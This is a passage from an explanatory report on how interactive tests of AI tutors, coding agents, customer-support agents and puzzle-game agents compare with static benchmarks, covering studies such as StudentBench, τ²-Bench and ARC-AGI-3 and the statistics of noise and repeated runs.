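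That conclusion holds for mathematics and for both parts of the test combined, but the researchers couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal part alone. Most students were 18 to 23, and each had only an hour of tutoring, so the result may not apply to a child who needs months of help.

An AI tutor can also beat ordinary classes when its design draws on research about teaching. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in a real educational setting. The comparison was demanding because in active learning, students work on problems in class instead of only listening. Adak and colleagues cite the trial as one of several controlled studies in which well-structured tutoring improved learning.

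The most direct measure of what students could do next comes from a trial with 165 British students aged 13 to 15, which Stanford's *Research Notes* describes. On later, harder topics, the success rate was 66 percent for students who had chatted with Google's LearnLM, 61 percent for those who had chatted with a human tutor and 56 percent for those who had received prewritten hints. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages and approved 76.4 percent with little or no editing, so the LearnLM result partly reflects their work. With only 165 students, a five-point difference could also be due to chance.

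### Scores and learning gains for the same tutors

Testing whether a benchmark predicts learning requires both benchmark scores and learning results for the same tutors. StudentBench comes closest to providing both. It measured learning with 13 AI tutors for each part of the test. Northcutt and colleagues also had 51 expert human tutors compare lesson plans and practice problems from different models, and they automatically checked the tutoring conversations for six features, such as asking the student to explain. Anthropic's models did well in all three resulting rankings.

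The study's headline findings treat these rankings and the learning gains separately, so they don't show how well the rankings predict the gains. The results suggest at most a loose connection. Gemma 4 31B, an open model that cost about seven cents a session, produced gains statistically equivalent to those of human tutors. The AI tutor with the highest average gain was different in each of the seven subject areas, so no single ranking could have identified the best tutor for every subject.

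Neither observation is strong evidence. The researchers tested each AI tutor against the human tutors without correcting for the number of tests, and the p-value for Gemma was .044. If the tutors were about equally good, chance alone would produce many different winners.

Students tended to dispute fewer answers from tutors that experts ranked higher for practice problems, with a correlation of 0.71 in mathematics. This suggests the experts could recognise sound problems, although students who dispute an answer may be wrong.

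Northcutt and colleagues have released their data, so others can calculate the missing correlation, but the result will probably be noisy. The study has about 150 sessions per AI tutor, and students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16.4 points, so each tutor's average gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Two tutors' averages would need to differ by about 3.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant, which is more than half the benefit of AI tutoring over watching videos.

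This noise limits how well any benchmark could appear to predict learning. If the tutors' true average gains had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest correlation we could expect is

√[1.5² / (1.5² + 1.3²)] ≈ 0.76

even for a benchmark that ranked the tutors perfectly. With 12 tutors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a useful but imperfect benchmark could easily fail the test.

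LearnLM scored well on MathTutorBench and did at least as well as human tutors in the British trial, so the benchmark and trial results agree. But when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested a version of LearnLM on a simulated student, it raised the student's success rate by only 4.3 points, far less than GPT-4o did. Anyone choosing a tutor by that result would have rejected LearnLM. The versions and tasks differed, and human supervisors may have improved LearnLM's messages in the trial, so this one case can't show which kind of test is more reliable.

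Developers also often collect students' opinions as a score, but these are a weak guide to learning. In the fencing experiment, people who found the feedback more helpful did somewhat better on the practised skills, but the correlation was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in scores. Even that may overstate the value of ratings, since people who did well in practice would naturally think better of the feedback. Walker and colleagues describe an English trial with 344 students in which those who studied with a chatbot learned less than those who took notes, even though students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

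A convincing test of a benchmark would require many students. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two tutors, researchers need about 16/d² students per tutor. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, that is about 1,600 students per tutor, or 16,000 to rank ten tutors.

Trials now under way are more modest. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) registers a British trial whose main measure is a standardized mathematics test. Its groups will include students with expert human tutors and students whose AI support draws on their past performance and misconceptions. The trial could show whether using that information helps people learn. Researchers could then compare that result with tests of whether tutors adapt to their students.

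## Feedback-driven tests of agents that are not tutors

Tests of models that write code, help customers and play games suggest that fixed tests are poor guides to interactive performance in other fields as well as in education, where so much depends on the student. In some of these tests, researchers give a model the same tasks with and without interaction, which shows how much difference the interaction makes.

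### Hints for a model writing code

*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) describes a test set up as a kind of job interview. One model, the interviewee, writes a program, and another, the interviewer, has a reference solution and gives hints.

The 55 tasks come from DevAI, a collection of machine-learning programming problems. Each task has a requirement graph, which lists what the program must do and which requirements depend on others. One task is to build a program that judges the sentiment of tweets:

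| Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Load the tweets | Nothing |
| 2. Clean the text | 1 |
| 3. Turn the words into numbers | 1, 2 |
| 4. Train a classifier | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5. Save its accuracy to a file | 2, 3, 4 |

A requirement counts only if the program also meets everything it depends on:

Score = requirements met along with all their prerequisites / total requirements

After each attempt, the interviewer sees the program, its output and any error messages. Its instructions are to point out exactly one concrete problem per hint, deal with unmet prerequisites first, and give only as much help as the interviewee needs to find the mistake. The interviewee then resubmits the whole program, and the process repeats until the interviewer considers every requirement met or the attempts run out.

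The table shows the average percentage of requirements that five OpenAI models met, with GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer.

| Interviewee | Without hints | With hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.0 | 45.6 | -9.5 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.8 | 54.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.5 | 6.6 | -28.8 |

With hints, o4-mini rose from third place to first and GPT-4.1 mini fell from second to fourth. The average scores of two of the five models fell, and a third barely changed. These results are evidence that models differ in their ability to use feedback and that a first attempt doesn't measure this ability. They don't support the more general conclusion of Rontogiannis and colleagues that single-turn benchmarks severely underestimate what models can do.

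The design also leaves some doubt about how much the hints themselves mattered, because models with hints get several attempts and slightly different instructions. A fairer comparison would give models without hints the same number of attempts, with only a request to check the program again.

### How a tie can break

Suppose two models write equally good first programs for the tweet task. Both programs load and clean the tweets and contain a working classifier, but they don't turn the words into numbers, and they save the accuracy in the wrong place. Each program scores 0.4, because the classifier doesn't count until the program completes the step before it, turning the words into numbers.

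| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After a hint about turning words into numbers | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After a second hint | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Model A fixes the problem, and the classifier that comes after it now counts too. Model B also fixes it but omits the cleaning step when it rewrites the program, so only loading the tweets counts. The second hint has to address that missing step, so B's accuracy file stays in the wrong place.

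The evaluator can now calculate two measures that a single attempt can't provide:

Gain per hint = (final score - first score) / number of hints

Recovery = errors repaired by the end / errors made

Model A gains 0.3 per hint and repairs both of its errors, while Model B gains 0.2 and repairs two of its three. Gain per hint depends partly on where the errors are, since one early repair can make several later requirements count, so the fairest comparison is between models that start from the same faulty program.

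The real results contain a similar tie. o3-mini and GPT-4.1 mini were less than a point apart without hints and 11 points apart with them. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the 55 tasks, the 11-point difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. o4-mini's two-point lead over o3-mini could easily be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's collapse may have a cause similar to Model B's. Rontogiannis and colleagues report that it had trouble reproducing a complete solution and retaining earlier corrections. The final score counts only the last version, although a human programmer would probably go back to the previous version if the new one was worse.

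### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Interaction can lower scores even when nobody comments on the model's work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In a problem from GSM8K, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours and then have to change its answer to five, since Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

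The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. They ran each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original wording, all the pieces in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. Putting the pieces in one message preserved 95 percent of the original performance, so the rewording had little effect. Spreading them over a conversation lowered performance by an average of 39 percent, even though a model could attempt an answer after every message and succeeded if any attempt was right.

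Here too, some models with nearly equal scores on a static test had very different scores on an interactive one. On tasks that required commands for other software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.4 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0 with the original instructions. When the instructions arrived in pieces, Claude scored 33.3 and Llama scored 71.0.

Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, guessed at missing details and then relied on their earlier answers. Reminders helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the instructions came in pieces, 65.3 when each message repeated everything so far, and 76.6 when a final message restated the whole request. It scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces together in a new conversation. The final reminder contained the same information as the new conversation, so something earlier in the original conversation was probably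 still interfering.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the model's own replies were to blame. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on software commands but fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier drafts may have been useful. Deleting a model's old replies is therefore a poor general remedy.

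They also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. In 76 of 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong result, at least one replacement turned failure into success. Some of these successes may be luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. If each unedited rerun had a 10 percent chance of success, six independent reruns would produce at least one success 47 percent of the time. But when the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs, so luck is unlikely to explain everything.

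Newer models still lose performance in these conversations. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33 percent in a retest of models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Among the models Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok had the best score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in systems that search documents before answering, where single-turn quality didn't predict how well a system handled a conversation.

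Training may remove much of this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model to handle incomplete instructions by using its own answers to complete ones, and concludes that most of the gap can be closed. But the simulated user in that paper never changes its mind. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) includes simulated users who revise details or switch to another request, which is closer to how people behave.

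### A customer who has to act

In customer support, as in tutoring, the agent often can't take the necessary step itself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in this situation. For example, a simulated customer whose phone is in airplane mode might complain that mobile data isn't working. The agent can look up the account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings.

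The state consists of the company's records, the settings of a simulated phone and the conversation so far. On each turn, the agent either sends a message or uses a software tool, for example to turn on roaming. Its feedback is the customer's reply or the tool's output. In the telecom tasks, a program judges success by the final state, such as whether the phone has service, regardless of how polite or well written the conversation was.

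Barres and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass^4 is 50 percent. The other has an even chance of success in each run of every task, so its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it always solves, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

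In the original experiments, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74 percent of retail tasks, 56 percent of airline tasks and 34 percent of telecom tasks. The simulated customer had tools only in telecom. These scores are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

When agents controlled the phone themselves instead of guiding a customer, their success rate on the same telecom problems was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. The gap resembles the difference between solving an equation and helping a student solve it. But the agents working alone also received a summary of the problem and the conditions for success, so better information may explain some of the gap.

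Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was a patient office administrator than when it was a retired librarian who was anxious about technology. When the customer had no described personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests agents in unfamiliar puzzle games, with no conversation. The agent is not told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting.

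The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The feedback is the next picture of the grid, and possibly the end of the level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that an agent can also restart a level, which counts as an action. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

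For an agent that takes at least as many actions as the human baseline, the score for a completed level is

Level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 50 scores 4 percent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. An agent could score 30 percent overall by finishing every level with about 1.8 times the baseline number of actions, or by matching the baseline on only some of the levels. Readers need to see completion and efficiency separately to tell these cases apart.

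Ten people tried each game, and the foundation required at least two of them to finish it. The human baseline is a middling performance among only those who completed the level, so a score of 100 percent does not mean that an average person would do as well.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. In March, the best of the four models in the launch results scored 0.5 percent. By July 24, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The table shows some autumn results from ARC Prize's *Results*, alongside scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier static benchmark of grid puzzles.

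| Model | ARC-AGI-2, static | ARC-AGI-3, interactive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3 | 2.8 |

Inkling 2 Small is 14 points behind GPT-6.2 on the static puzzles and 97 points behind on the interactive games. Part of the 97-point gap comes from squaring the efficiency, which heavily penalises slow solutions, but the comparison still shows how much a static score can miss. The leading models now score close to the maximum on the interactive test, so, like GSM8K, it does little to distinguish between them.

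Having to explore is only part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of ARC-AGI-3's public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, although it had scored only 0.4 percent on the benchmark's harder, semi-private games. The text versions didn't reproduce the original puzzles exactly, but the result suggests that seeing and reasoning about space were a large part of the challenge.

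### What the agent remembers

The software that connects a model to an interactive test, often called a harness, can greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, so memory may not account for the whole difference. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also used the second kind of harness when it got its perfect score.

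OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness. The only changes were to retain the model's reasoning and condense its history.

Neither harness is clearly fairer. An agent that can't remember its experiments will repeat them, and a real product would normally let it remember. But a harness written for one benchmark can supply the strategy that the benchmark is supposed to test. In the foundation's early trials, a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, judges a setting by whether it is general-purpose and available to every customer. According to The Decoder, he accepts that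 companies will use different settings as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

The same question applies to tutors, because an evaluator who tests a language model without the notes it would normally keep about a student may be measuring the harness more than the model.

### Faults in simulated users, hints and scoring

A simulated customer can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. A critical error is one that makes the task impossible.

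| Tasks | Conversations reviewed | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If these rates held for every task and each run were independent, a perfect agent would succeed in 88 percent of retail runs and have a pass^4 of only 60 percent. In telecom, its pass^4 would be 78 percent. The simulated customer's errors may therefore cause some of an agent's apparent inconsistency. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and determines what the customer sees. Constraining the customer this way seems better than adding more written instructions, although three critical errors in 50 conversations are too few to estimate the telecom rate precisely.

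Simulated users also talk differently from people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that people used a median of 34 words to reveal each part of a request, 40 percent fewer than any simulator tested, and often repeated themselves. UserLM-2.0 came closest to the pace of real conversations. An agent that handles long, orderly messages well may have more trouble with short ones.

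Hints can give away too much of the answer. In one of the coding interviews, the hint named the library, function, dataset and configuration from the reference solution. Models improved most on requirements involving datasets and software environments, where such details are especially useful. Experts rated a sample of 100 hints 4.32 out of 5 on average, but a hint can be useful because it gives away the answer. The evaluator could score leakage separately, as some tutoring benchmarks do, and check whether the model can apply the correction to a similar task without another hint.

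With GPT-4o mini as the interviewer, hints improved most models only slightly. Scores with hints depend on the interviewer as well as the model being tested, so a ranking is more convincing if it holds with several interviewers.

Scores for code can also be wrong. Rontogiannis and colleagues checked their reference solutions with the automatic judge that marked the models, and the solutions met only 92.6 percent of the requirements. Some relied on datasets that were no longer available, and the judge rejected some correct work. A model could therefore lose marks for a program as good as the reference.

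*MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, mentions a τ²-Bench release with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Scores from before and after the fixes aren't directly comparable. The paper also describes a rule that excludes runs that crash, even when the agent caused the crash with a malformed tool call. This can overstate an unreliable agent's success rate. If an agent's own mistakes crash 10 percent of its runs and it succeeds in 60 percent of the rest, its reported success rate is 60 percent, but it succeeds in only 54 percent of all runs.

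### Repeated runs and their price

Even with a sound simulator and scorer, one run per task is weak evidence. Language models generate text partly at random, and an early difference in a conversation can change the rest of it. Laban and Hayashi define a model's unreliability on an instruction as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores over ten runs. Spreading instructions over a conversation more than doubled this gap, while the 90th percentile, their measure of aptitude, fell by only 16 percent.

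These measures are easy to misread when each run is scored only as right or wrong. A model that succeeds in seven of ten runs has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so its aptitude score is perfect and its unreliability score is the worst possible. The result still shows that models could often solve the tasks on a good run, but the success rate is easier to interpret.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, improves reliability less in a conversation. With complete instructions, lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. When the instructions came in pieces and the simulated user's temperature stayed at 1, the same change reduced unreliability only from 41.0 to 31.8. With both temperatures at 0, it was still around 30.

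The best remedy is to run each task several times and publish the spread. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, one run of each of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-Bench gives a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. A difference between two such agents would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant. Four runs per task would at best halve the standard error.

Some tests are affordable to run repeatedly. One run of all 279 τ²-Bench tasks cost about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, so four runs would cost about $160. Laban and Hayashi spent about $5,000 on more than 200,000 conversations, or roughly 2.5 cents each. ARC-AGI-3 is far more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's two runs of 55 games cost $26,000 and $19,000, or about $470 and $350 per game. To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent that takes more than five times the human median number of actions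 on a level. This has little effect on the score, because an agent that slow would earn only about 4 percent for finishing, but it leaves unknown whether the agent would eventually have worked out the game.
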